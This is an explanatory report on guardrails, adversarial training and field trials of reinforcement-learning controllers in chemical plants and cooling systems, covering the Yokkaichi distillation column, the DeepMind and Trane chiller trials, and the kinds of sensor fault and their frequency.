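# Guardrails and Adversarial Training for Industrial Machine-Learning Controllers

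## Learned controllers and the safety layers of an industrial plant

Chemical reactors, distillation columns and cooling systems need constant small adjustments to keep their temperatures, pressures, flows and levels near the intended values. Automatic controllers make most of these adjustments, and for decades they have followed formulas that an engineer chose and tuned. A learned controller instead gets its rule for choosing actions by fitting a model to data or by trial and error in a simulator. Learned rules can handle processes that are too nonlinear or changeable for a fixed formula, but they can also fail in unexpected ways, for instance when a sensor sticks or the plant enters conditions absent from the training data. To guard against such failures, engineers train the model on examples of bad input and add guardrails, which are separate checks that can block, change or replace the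 model's inputs or outputs. Both measures supplement the many control and safety systems that a plant already has.

### The layers already in place

The basic unit of process control is the loop. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology, the programmable equipment that senses and moves physical things. A sensor measures a property of the process. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the setpoint, and computes a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the correction. Operation is closed-loop when the controller's corrections reach the equipment without a person entering them, and manual when a person sets the valve.

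Most controllers in the chemical industry use a single formula, PID control (for proportional, integral and derivative). Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, write it in this form, where $e_t$ is the gap between the measured and the desired value at time $t$:

$$u_t = u_{ss} + K_P\,e_t + K_I \sum e_t\,\Delta t + K_D\,\dot e_t$$

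Here $u_{ss}$ is the action that would hold the process steady at its target. The other terms correct for the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing, and an engineer tunes the three gains $K$. (In most chemical loops $K_D$ is zero.) The formula takes little computation and is easy to inspect, but it has no term for a limit. If a reactor must never exceed some temperature, the engineer can account for that only indirectly, by tuning the gains. In practice, a learned controller often competes with a loop that works less well than the textbook one. *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (2016) repeats an industry estimate that 30% of the loops in a typical plant run in manual mode and only 25% actually improve the process.

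Loops can also stack. In cascade control a slow outer loop chooses the setpoint of a fast inner one: the outer loop watches the temperature of a reactor and tells the inner loop how warm to keep the jacket of fluid around it. Model predictive control (MPC), where a plant has it, usually sits in this supervisory position, above the PID loops. At every step it solves a small planning problem, which apart from a term for the final state looks like this:

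$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k), \quad g(x_k,u_k)\le 0$$

The function $f$ is a model of the process, which predicts the next condition $x_{k+1}$ from the present condition and action; $\ell$ is the cost of each step; and $g$ expresses the limits. MPC applies only the first action of the best plan it finds, then takes a new measurement and plans again. It includes the limits explicitly in its calculation, which PID control cannot do. However, MPC depends on $f$, so a wrong model gives wrong plans, and a very detailed one may take too long to solve. In some plants, a further layer of real-time optimisation works out the most economical trajectory and passes it down to MPC and PID. *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026) describes this arrangement for batch processes.

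A distributed control system connects the control loops across a plant. Its supervisory computer sends setpoints to local controllers and collects their data. Operators monitor the process on screens, where they can also change setpoints and other controller settings.

A plant's ordinary control equipment exists mainly to make product, and the equipment whose first job is safety is, or should be, separate. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes this arrangement in *Control systems*, its guidance for sites with major accident hazards. Alarms tell an operator that something has left its normal range and needs attention. A trip detects that the process is passing a safe limit and automatically returns the equipment to a safe state. HSE reserves the word "interlock" for logic that prevents a dangerous command from taking effect, but the difference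 matters little for learned controllers, so here "interlock" means any fixed logic, independent of the controller, that stops or isolates equipment at a limit. The most formal version is the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and which engineers design to an international standard. NIST notes that these systems were historically quite isolated from the rest of the control equipment, though some newer designs share information with it.

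HSE gives figures for how far each layer can be trusted. A site may claim no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, for an ordinary control system, and one in a billion hours for the best protective systems. Operators typically fail to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten, or perhaps one in a hundred where the site has taken exceptional care over alarms and training. HSE also tells sites to count a control system failure as a possible cause of an accident, and never to count the control system as a defence against one. It seems to follow that a site can take no safety credit for a learned controller that takes over ordinary control, however well it performs, and that the other layers must be adequate on the assumption that it will eventually do something dangerous. HSE briefly mentions learning systems, saying that using one for direct process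 control "should be considered novel" and needs its own risk assessment. The guidance was written when parts of the main international standard were still in draft, and its description of such systems as "novel" is now more dated than its advice.

Safety layers add protection only if they fail independently. *Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards in Britain, describes a disaster in which three alarms failed together. On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire was filling with petrol. Its level gauge stuck at 03:05. All three alarms depended on that gauge, so none could sound, and the control room staff routinely relied on them. An independent switch, set higher up, should have closed the inlet valves, but it was inoperable because its installers had not fitted the padlock that held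 its test lever in the working position. They apparently thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device. Petrol began to overflow at 05:37, and more than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people.

No learned controller was involved in this. But a learned controller acts on readings from the same kind of gauge, and a stuck gauge is about the simplest bad input it could receive.

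### What a learned controller computes

A learned controller puts a fitted function in the place of the PID formula or the MPC search. At time $t$ the process is in some state $x_t$, its true physical condition. The sensors supply a reading $y_t$. The policy $\pi$ is the function that turns the reading into an action:

$$u_t = \pi(y_t)$$

The process then moves to a new state $x_{t+1}$, which depends on the old state, the action and any disturbances. Textbooks, including Brandner and Lucia's, often let the policy act on the state itself. This report keeps the sensor reading $y_t$ separate from the state $x_t$, because a sensor fault is a difference between $y_t$ and the reading that $x_t$ should have produced.

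In reinforcement learning (RL), the trial-and-error method behind many learned controllers, each step also yields a reward $r_t$, a single number that is higher the better the step went. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected total as large as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Control engineers tend to minimise a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed.

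A constraint is a condition that the process must satisfy regardless of the reward, and it takes the same form as in MPC: $g(x_t,u_t)\le 0$. Constraints are harder to handle in RL than in MPC. According to Brandner and Lucia, developers in practice mostly turn the constraint into a penalty and subtract it from the reward, so the policy learns to trade violations off against other rewards. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, define the requirement more strictly, as a minimum probability that the state stays within its limits at each step. They add that the usual framework for constrained RL satisfies constraints only in expectation, which is typically not enough for engineering. For example, a reactor can respect its temperature limit on average and still exceed it at times.

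A small example makes the symbols concrete, and it will recur. A tank has a cross-section of 2 square metres, and liquid leaves it at a steady 0.2 cubic metres a minute. Once a minute a learned controller takes the reading $y_t$ from the level gauge and chooses the inflow $u_t$, in cubic metres a minute, for the minute to come. The target level is 2.5 m and the high limit is 3.0 m. The state is the true level $h_t$, in metres, and it changes by the net volume added divided by the cross-section:

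$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \frac{u_t - 0.2}{2}$$

The constraint is $h_t \le 3.0$. A natural reward would be $-(h_t-2.5)^2$, which is greatest when the level is on target.

### Where the learned controller sits

The harm a bad action can do depends largely on what stands between the policy and the equipment. In *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) review the points at which a learned component can intervene in the control of heating and cooling plant. They find that the physical loop of sensor, controller and valve stays the same wherever the learned component intervenes.

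The most cautious arrangement is advisory mode, which keeps the learned controller out of the control loop. The controller recommends an action and a person decides whether to apply it, so a wrong recommendation has no effect unless the person accepts it. This offers protection, but HSE's figures for operators are a reason not to rely on it too heavily. People also change when they work with a system that is usually right. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partner agencies in seven countries, including the US, warns that operators may miss safety information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skill of running the equipment by hand.

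A learned controller can instead choose setpoints and leave the PID loops to hold them. In the typical form, described by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, the setpoint must lie within a fixed band and changes far less often than the loop beneath it acts. The characteristic error is that the plant accurately tracks the wrong target. If the band is set correctly, a poor choice is more likely to waste energy or spoil product than to cause an emergency, because the lower loops still reject disturbances and an operator has some time to notice. Much recent research favours this arrangement or a similar one. Gu (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used RL to find good operating parameters in a public simulation of an industrial process, then passed them to an ordinary tuned PID controller. Brandner and Lucia trained a policy to choose the parameters of a batch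 recipe, along with the PID gains, for a simulated polymerisation reactor. They argue that a policy that makes a few such decisions per batch is easier to train and to keep within hard limits than one that moves the valves throughout.

With direct control, the policy sets the valve or pump itself, as the example tank's controller does. No PID loop remains underneath to correct it, and a bad action reaches the process within one control cycle. In its guidance, CISA urges caution about this use in particular, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues observe that even here the policy rarely replaces conventional control completely. In one energy system they discuss, a conventional low-level controller adapts each action to the limits of the storage equipment. The developers also added penalties for violations to the reward, to give the policy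 a better signal to learn from, but they kept the low-level controller. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) built a direct-control system for hotels, described in *From Data to Valves*. Every five minutes, its policy chooses a position for each cooling unit's chilled-water valve, within fixed limits that contain no learned parameters. So far it has run on 104 units only in shadow mode, in which the system logs the policy's choices but does not execute them.

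CISA's guidance also maps where machine learning is currently used in plants. It uses the Purdue model, a long-standing scheme for sorting industrial equipment and networks into levels by their distance from the physical process.

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Data for training models; spotting significant deviations |
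| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that run individual loops | Lightweight pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing and maintaining a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Distributed control systems, operator screens | Early detection of equipment anomalies |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management systems, data archives | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
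| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | Workflow optimisation; analysis of exported plant data |

Machine learning, mostly predictive models, typically appears at levels 0 to 3, and large language models at levels 4 and 5. Nearly everything in the right-hand column predicts, classifies or recommends, and only the level 1 entry comes close to acting on the process. A learned controller that writes setpoints would belong at level 2 or 3, and one that moves valves at level 1, so both would act on the process more directly than most of the examples the agencies listed. The guidance also recommends tests and failsafes for such systems.

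### Changing the model and surrounding it

Training on bad input changes the policy $\pi$. Bad input is any reading that misrepresents the process, such as the stuck level at Buncefield, or a true reading unlike those in the training data. Developers include examples of it in the training, and the resulting policy should choose tolerable actions when similar input occurs in the plant. A guardrail leaves $\pi$ unchanged and checks $y_t$ before the policy receives it, or $u_t$ before the valve does. It may substitute a safer action (a safety filter calculates one) or hand over to a fallback controller, often a plain PID loop.

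Neither adversarial training nor a guardrail can replace the other. Training can make bad actions rarer, but by itself it sets no bound on how bad the remaining ones are, and it gives little assurance about faults that nobody thought to include. A guardrail can set a bound, but it does not improve the policy, and a plant whose guardrail intervenes all day has in effect gone back to its old controller. The bound also depends on the accuracy of the guardrail's information. Suppose the example tank had a check that shut off the inflow whenever the level read 3.0 m, and the check used the same gauge as the learned controller. If that gauge stuck at 2.4 m, the check could not act, just as the three alarms at Buncefield could not sound.

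## What happened when learned controllers ran a chemical plant and two cooling systems

Since 2022, a learned controller has operated two valves on a distillation column belonging to ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. In trials published the same year, Google, its AI lab DeepMind and the equipment company Trane used another to run the cooling plants of two large facilities. The column's controller has run for far longer, but the cooling trials are more informative because the engineers published their algorithm and much of what went wrong.

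### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The column, at the company's Yokkaichi plant, purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. The two valves affect the column's liquid level and how much of its heat comes from other processes' waste heat rather than steam. Weather and feed changes keep upsetting the balance. The plant's engineers had tried and failed to automate the valves with conventional control, so operators adjusted both by hand about every 15 minutes. In a talk covered in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the company chose this column because it did not want to replace loops that already worked well.

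The controller came from Yokogawa, which also supplies the plant's distributed control system. Its RL algorithm, FKDPP (factorial kernel dynamic policy programming), needs only about 30 attempts to learn, according to Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). These attempts all took place in a simulator of the plant, where mistakes did no damage.

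Engineers then checked the policy in two rounds, according to Yokogawa's announcement of the field test (2022). With past operating data, they checked whether the policy's control was stable and how it responded to problems. With live data, they also checked product quality and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with the policy's instructions. If the policy's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, they trained it further. The project also included six months in advisory mode, in which operators typed in the valve settings they accepted.

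The controller took over the valves on 17 January 2022. It ran for 35 days (840 hours), against a target of 30, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. It stopped on 21 February for scheduled maintenance. The operators were nervous at first. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of.

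The test resumed after the maintenance and ran for about a year. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller. Outdoor temperatures had varied by about 40°C over the year, and steam use was 40% lower than under manual control. According to a footnote, that figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the column's total steam use may not have fallen by 40%. In 2026, Sakura reported more than four years of routine operation without problems related to the model.

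Yokogawa's accounts seem to disagree about whether the model was replaced after a maintenance shutdown. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, and cites this as evidence of robustness. The later account says a new, more stable version started work in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Both can be true if they refer to different shutdowns. Otherwise, it is unclear whether the policy ever worked on a modified plant without retraining.

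Sakura said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." Rule-based limits constrained the policy, and the existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutoff devices stayed in service. Operators could stop the AI at any time, and the companies planned in advance how staff would respond if it malfunctioned.

The fallback looks like the weakest of these protections. Staff told Yokogawa that they could simply return to normal operation if things went wrong, but on this column that meant a person setting two valves every 15 minutes, because no conventional control loop had managed the job. After years of automation, that person would have little practice, and CISA's guidance warns about this loss of skill.

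### The same project in government documents

The project almost certainly also appears in Japanese government documents at an earlier stage, when the controller only advised operators. The *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, includes among its seven cases an RL controller for a distillation column, developed by Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR. JSR's synthetic rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. A casebook from METI, Japan's industry ministry, describes the Yokogawa and JSR project as AI control of a butadiene plant and covers the same subsidy programme that Yokogawa names in its own announcement.

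According to the ministries' summary, Yokogawa trained the policy on simulator data and tested it on the past year's data from the real equipment. Testing on real data is useful because a policy can do well in a simulator by exploiting the simulator's errors, and a full year of data covers every season. In such a test, engineers can feed the policy an old reading $y_t$ and see which action $u_t$ it recommends, but the next recorded reading followed from what the operator did, not from the recommendation. The test can therefore show whether individual actions look sensible, but not how a series of them would have affected the column. It also covers only the faults that occurred that year.

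The same summary describes a separate, similarly named project by ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks. Their controller was meant to act on the plant directly, and the developers specified that it should give a warning whenever conditions left the range it had learned from ("this is an unknown field"). They also aimed to limit how often the system mistook unfamiliar conditions for familiar ones. A limit on the controller's output cannot provide such a warning, because an action can be within its limits and still be wrong for the conditions.

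### What four years without trouble can show

Nearly all the evidence about the column comes from its operator and from Yokogawa, the controller's vendor. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage, and one of its executives wrote the Chemical Processing article. There is still little reason to doubt the basic facts, because a manufacturer is unlikely to keep a controller for four years if it spoils the product.

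The record is much weaker evidence about dangerous failures as rare as HSE's figure for ordinary control systems, one in 100,000 hours. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda$ is about $3/T$. Four years is about 35,000 hours, so four years without a dangerous failure rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates worse than about one in 11,700 hours. Supporting HSE's figure with the same confidence would take about 34 years without a dangerous failure.

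Even that calculation covers the policy and its guardrails together. If a rule-based limit had stopped a bad valve movement, the record would still show safe operation. The published accounts give no count of such interventions and describe no period in which the policy ran without the limits. Running it that way would be hard to justify on a working column, but without that comparison nobody can tell how much of the good record is due to the policy alone.

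### How the cooling controller chose an action

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that learned from the two sites it ran because it had no accurate simulator. The sites were a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, a chiller plant cools water, which then cools the air in the buildings. A rule-based controller normally decides which chillers, pumps and cooling towers run and sets their target temperatures and flows. The learned controller took over most of these decisions, making them every five minutes, and left the lower control loops to hold the setpoints.

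The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on its observations. An action constraint, such as a maximum chiller setpoint, is easy to check before acting. An observation constraint applies to a later sensor reading, such as a supply water temperature that must stay at or below 45°F, so checking it in advance requires a prediction. Ten neural networks made these predictions. They had the same design but started from different random weights and were trained on the data in different orders. Their predictions tended to agree where data were plentiful, so the spread among them served as a measure of uncertainty.

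Each decision took four steps:

1. The controller generated up to 100,000 candidate actions, all of which satisfied the action constraints. Most were close to the current settings.
2. The networks predicted, for each candidate, the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each constrained reading would reach. This gave a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every prediction.
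3. The controller discarded any candidate that was predicted to break an observation constraint, after allowing for uncertainty. For a reading $c$ with upper limit $u$, a candidate survived only if $\mu_c + \sigma_c \le u$.
4. From the survivors, the controller usually chose the action with the lowest $\mu_E + \sigma_E$, where $E$ is energy use. In 5% of decisions it explored instead, drawing at random with a preference for low $\mu_E - \sigma_E$.

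The sign of $\sigma_E$ in the last step determines whether the controller acts cautiously or explores. Adding the uncertainty favours actions that are well understood and use little energy, while subtracting it favours actions that might turn out to use little energy. In the third step, uncertainty always counts against a candidate. Suppose two candidates both have a predicted peak water temperature of 44.2°F, against the limit of 45°F, and the networks' standard deviation is 0.5°F for the first and 1.0°F for the second. Adding the standard deviation gives 44.7°F and 45.2°F, so the controller keeps the first and discards the second.

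The third step works like a safety filter, but it is part of the learned controller and depends on the accuracy of the networks' predictions. Luo and colleagues note that the action constraints always hold, whereas the observation constraints hold if the predictions are correct. Independent protection came from outside the learned controller. The building management system ran its own safety checks and could change an action before it reached the equipment. The old controller was the default, and it took over again if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Staff on either side could also switch the AI off, but only a person on Trane's side could switch it back on.

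The engineers also used hand-written rules instead of the networks to choose how many chillers to run. A chiller was not allowed to turn on or off more than once in two hours, so this choice required looking much further ahead than 15 minutes.

To measure the savings, the team alternated the old and new controllers daily for three months at each site. They excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it met the observation constraints about as often as the old controller. Engineers had tuned the old controller before the trial, so the baseline was probably better than average. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment runs near capacity and there is less to optimise. Because the trials took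 place between seasons, savings in midsummer could be lower.

This comparison is much better than any available for the ENEOS column, but it is between two complete systems. Luo and colleagues did not test the controller with individual parts removed, because each version would have needed a long run in varied weather. The 9% and 13% figures therefore show that the system as a whole saved energy, but not which protection prevented which failure.

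### What the cooling trials revealed about data

The team started with less than a year of records from the old controller. It had followed fixed rules and hardly ever changed many of its settings, which left a serious gap in the records. Suppose the example tank's old controller had always kept the inflow at 0.2 cubic metres a minute, equal to the outflow, so that the level never moved. A model trained on those records could predict that the next level always equals the present one, and it would be right every time. But it would predict the same for an inflow of 0.6 cubic metres a minute, when the level would really rise by 0.2 m in a minute.

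The networks had a similar problem. Their predictions often depended only on the state of the plant, not on the proposed action, yet their error on the records was low. Such a model makes the same prediction for all 100,000 candidate actions, so it can't help choose between them, and the constraint check passes either all of them or none.

The team could not detect the problem from ordinary accuracy scores, so they wrote what they called unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on pieces of software. Each test took a real moment from the data, changed only one action, and compared the change in the model's prediction with the change that engineers expected. For the tank, a test might raise the inflow by 0.1 cubic metres a minute, and the predicted next level should then rise by 0.05 m. For the cooling plants, one test switched from two chillers to one. In the records, two chillers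 used more energy than one at a low cooling load and less at a high load, and a good model had to reproduce that pattern.

The team collected a few dozen such relationships from experts and historical data, and combined the tests into a single score:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{r}\,\mathbb{E}_{d}\left[\frac{|\text{predicted change}_{d,r} - \text{expected change}_{d,r}|}{\text{norm}_r}\right]$$

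Here $r$ runs over the relationships and $d$ over the data points, and $\text{norm}_r$ puts different quantities on a common scale. A lower score is better, and this score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

To pass the tests, the team cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and gave different groups of predictions their own sets of inputs. They accepted that this sometimes increased ordinary prediction error. The networks still could not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. The team solved this by training only on data collected while the learned controller was running, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much. The random exploration in the fourth step had given this data the variety that the old records lacked.

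Some sensor readings were missing, physically implausible or stuck at one value, and others were in different units from the constraints. Automatic checks caught many of these faults during operation, and the system could fill a short gap with an earlier reading. Staff discovered other faults only by watching performance closely, or because the learned controller had lost control of the plant.

Sensors also drifted. In one case, the thermometer in a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. The learned controller adapted by setting the chiller to 47°F, which gave a reading of 45°F at the pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it did save energy. But it works as intended only if the pipe's thermometer is the accurate one. If that thermometer had drifted instead, the water was really at 47°F, above the limit. And once a technician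 had corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setpoint would put the pipe at 47°F until new data changed the networks' predictions.

The last difficulty came from the constraints. Facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to write every limit as a formula. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities through a nested formula, and the managers could change some of those quantities. Limits that were sensible individually could conflict, and at some time steps no candidate action satisfied them all. The new controller was designed to hand control back to the old one when this happened, which was safe but unproductive. The team also found that the old controller took actions that the constraints barred the new one from taking. They worked with Trane to relax the rules, which required someone to know which limits protected the equipment and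 which were too strict.

### Other plants, and a controller that did worse outside its simulator

More plants have since tried running learned controllers in closed loop, though most of the evidence again comes from the companies involved. The largest step from the Yokkaichi column is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several controllers using Yokogawa's algorithm jointly run a unit that removes acid gases. According to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), the companies introduced the controllers in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions. In initial results, the unit used 10–15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity, but a detailed evaluation was still under way. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's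 Fadhili gas plant* reports that Yokogawa's engineers first tested the controllers in a simulator against a wide range of process disturbances.

Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, completed a trial of autonomous operation with Honeywell on a live production site. The figures in WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026), such as efficiency gains of up to 20%, are potential rather than measured results.

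Other companies still keep a person between the model and the plant. Evonik and Imubit (2026) deliberately began a pilot in Singapore in advisory mode. At Evonik's plants in Germany and Belgium, operators review a model's recommendations before acting on them. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after operators got a dashboard based on the model. Advisory mode can evidently deliver some of the savings without giving the model direct control of the plant.

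Power and energy companies have also run trials. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists RL controllers on four gas turbines, in several buildings and data centres, and at four large coal-fired power plants in China. The coal plant experiments lasted only 60 to 90 minutes each and raised combustion efficiency by at most 0.52%. Su and colleagues conclude that the technology has so far been used on low-risk, small-scale systems, though this describes the buildings better than the coal plants.

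Published failures are scarcer, and companies have little reason to announce them. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports one. The researchers trained a controller for an industrial heat and power system in a calibrated simulator, then ran it on the real system for three days.

| | Rules, simulated (90 days) | RL, simulated (90 days) | Rules, real (3 days) | RL, real (3 days) |
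|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Deviation in heat supply (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |

The RL controller did better than the rule-based one on all three measures in the simulator but worse on all three in reality. Three days is too short to conclude much from the small difference in cost. The supply deviation is harder to dismiss, since it almost quadrupled from simulator to reality for the RL controller and did not change for the rule-based one. The RL controller also behaved oddly in both settings, frequently switching the heat storage between charging and discharging and never using the system's second combined heat and power unit. At Yokkaichi, reviewers could send a policy back for retraining if they found its behaviour hard to explain.

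The accounts of these deployments describe simulator training, checks on recorded data and, at Fadhili, simulated disturbances, but none reports adversarial training. Su and colleagues mention it only in their roadmap, as a way to make future controllers more reliable in extreme weather and when the amount of renewable power varies.

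## Kinds of bad input and how examples of them are made

Developers use examples of bad input to train or test a learned controller. A plant's operating records contain few such examples, and those are easy to miss, so developers make most of their examples in a simulator. Their choice of method determines which faults the controller is exposed to before it is installed in the plant.

### Why operating records are a poor source

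Serious faults are rare on any one piece of equipment, and operators keep a plant away from dangerous conditions. Even deliberate experiments stay close to normal operating conditions. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) describes an experiment on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of an unstable chemical plant. To see how the process responded to disturbances, the researchers made small, irregular changes to the purge gas setpoint. They left temperatures alone because extra heat in such a reactor can speed up the reaction, which then releases more heat.

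The existing controllers also hide faults by correcting for them. In the same simulation, a change in the temperature of the cooling water barely affects the reactor, because the control loop moves the cooling valve to compensate. A search of only the reactor's temperature records would therefore miss the fault. The records may also show hardly any variation in the controllers' actions, as in the cooling trials.

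Mistakes in control also build up. An image classifier that mislabels one photograph gets an unrelated photograph next, but a controller's action changes the condition it will face a minute later. Suppose the example tank's controller has learned a simple proportional rule, which adds inflow when the level reads low:

$$u_t = 0.2 + 0.2\,(2.5 - y_t)$$

Suppose the gauge sticks when the level is 2.4 m. The rule gives an inflow of 0.22 cubic metres a minute, slightly more than the outflow, so the level rises by 1 cm a minute. The reading stays at 2.4 m, so the action stays the same, and after an hour the level reaches its limit of 3.0 m. Each of the 60 actions was a sensible response to a reading of 2.4 m. If the gauge had worked and the policy had made a similar mistake for some other reason, it would soon have received readings that the old controller never allowed to occur, and its training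 data would not have covered them.

### What the controller sees and what is happening

The table lists the main kinds of bad input, with the tank as the example. As before, $h_t$ is the true level and $y_t$ is the reading.

| Kind | What the controller sees | What is really happening |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Scattered readings, $y_t = h_t + n_t$, with errors $n_t$ that average zero | The level is steadier than it looks |
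| Bias and drift | Believable readings, $y_t = h_t + b$, where $b$ is constant (bias) or grows slowly (drift) | The level is off by $b$, even when the reading is on target |
| Stuck or missing reading | The same value every minute, or no value | The level moves unobserved |
| Delay | An old reading, $y_t = h_{t-d}$ | The level has moved in the last $d$ minutes |
| Actuator fault | Correct readings that do not respond to its actions as expected | The valve has not moved as commanded |
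| Unfamiliar but genuine conditions | Correct readings unlike those in training | The process has changed, for example because the outflow has doubled |
| Falsified readings or commands | Whatever values the attacker chooses, or correct readings that follow from a command it never gave | The attacker is moving the level, or hiding its movement |
| Corrupted training data | Correct readings | The policy learned a false relationship before it started work |

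The effect of delayed readings is easy to underestimate because each reading was once correct. With the proportional rule above, the tank level still settles if the readings are 15 minutes old. If they are 16 minutes old, the level swings above and below the target by growing amounts, because the controller keeps correcting errors that have already reversed.

A sticking valve also produces swings. Essinger, Venkat and Bauer, in *Seamless Implementation of a Novel Valves Stiction Detection Algorithm*, describe how friction holds the stem of an ageing valve in place until the controller's output has changed enough to overcome it. The stem then moves and sticks again, and both the output and the process reading oscillate. Plants usually record those two signals but not the flow through the valve, so nobody can look up what the valve actually did.

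Attackers can corrupt training data deliberately, which researchers call poisoning, but an ordinary fault can have the same effect. In *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained part of a heating and cooling controller on eight days of simulated data. They suggest that developers could collect the training data for a new building in its first few days and assume that it contained no faults. That may be optimistic, because faults are common in buildings.

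### How often faults and attacks occur

The best evidence on buildings comes from Crowe, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings*. They collected reports from fault-detection software, most covering at least a year, and analysed those for 3,660 air handlers and 53,865 of the smaller units that supply individual zones. On an average day, 40% of the air handlers and 30% of the smaller units had at least one reported fault. Sensors were among the components most often affected. Faults also lasted. Where the software ever reported a problem with supply-air humidity, it did so on 43% of days.

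These figures count software reports, not confirmed faults. A unit counted as faulty for the whole day even if the symptom lasted an hour, and the most common report, a mismatch between the supply air's temperature and its setpoint, can have many causes. Some reports were probably false alarms. But owners who pay for such software may look after their buildings better than most. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes over a quarter of the faults in one common type of zone unit to sensor bias and drift.

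For process plants, the evidence is older and mostly concerns valves. Desborough and Miller's *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* reports a survey of 26,000 PID loops from around 2000, which rated 32% of the loops as fair or poor. Valve problems accounted for about a third of those, or roughly one loop in ten overall. The abstract of *Control Loop Performance Assessment. 1. A Qualitative Approach for Stiction Diagnosis* gives a higher figure, stating that 20–30% of all loops oscillate because of valve friction or similar defects. Different definitions of a fault probably explain some of the gap. At a South African refinery that Desborough and Miller describe, seven valves from problem loops all failed a standard test for sticking, but only three were limiting their loop's performance.

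Deliberate manipulation is much rarer. Waterfall Security's *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) counts 57 publicly recorded cyber incidents with physical effects in heavy industry and critical infrastructure in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Waterfall sells security products, but it publishes the data behind its count. An outside commentary, Peterson's *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025* (2026), calls the number very small and largely unchanged since 2022.

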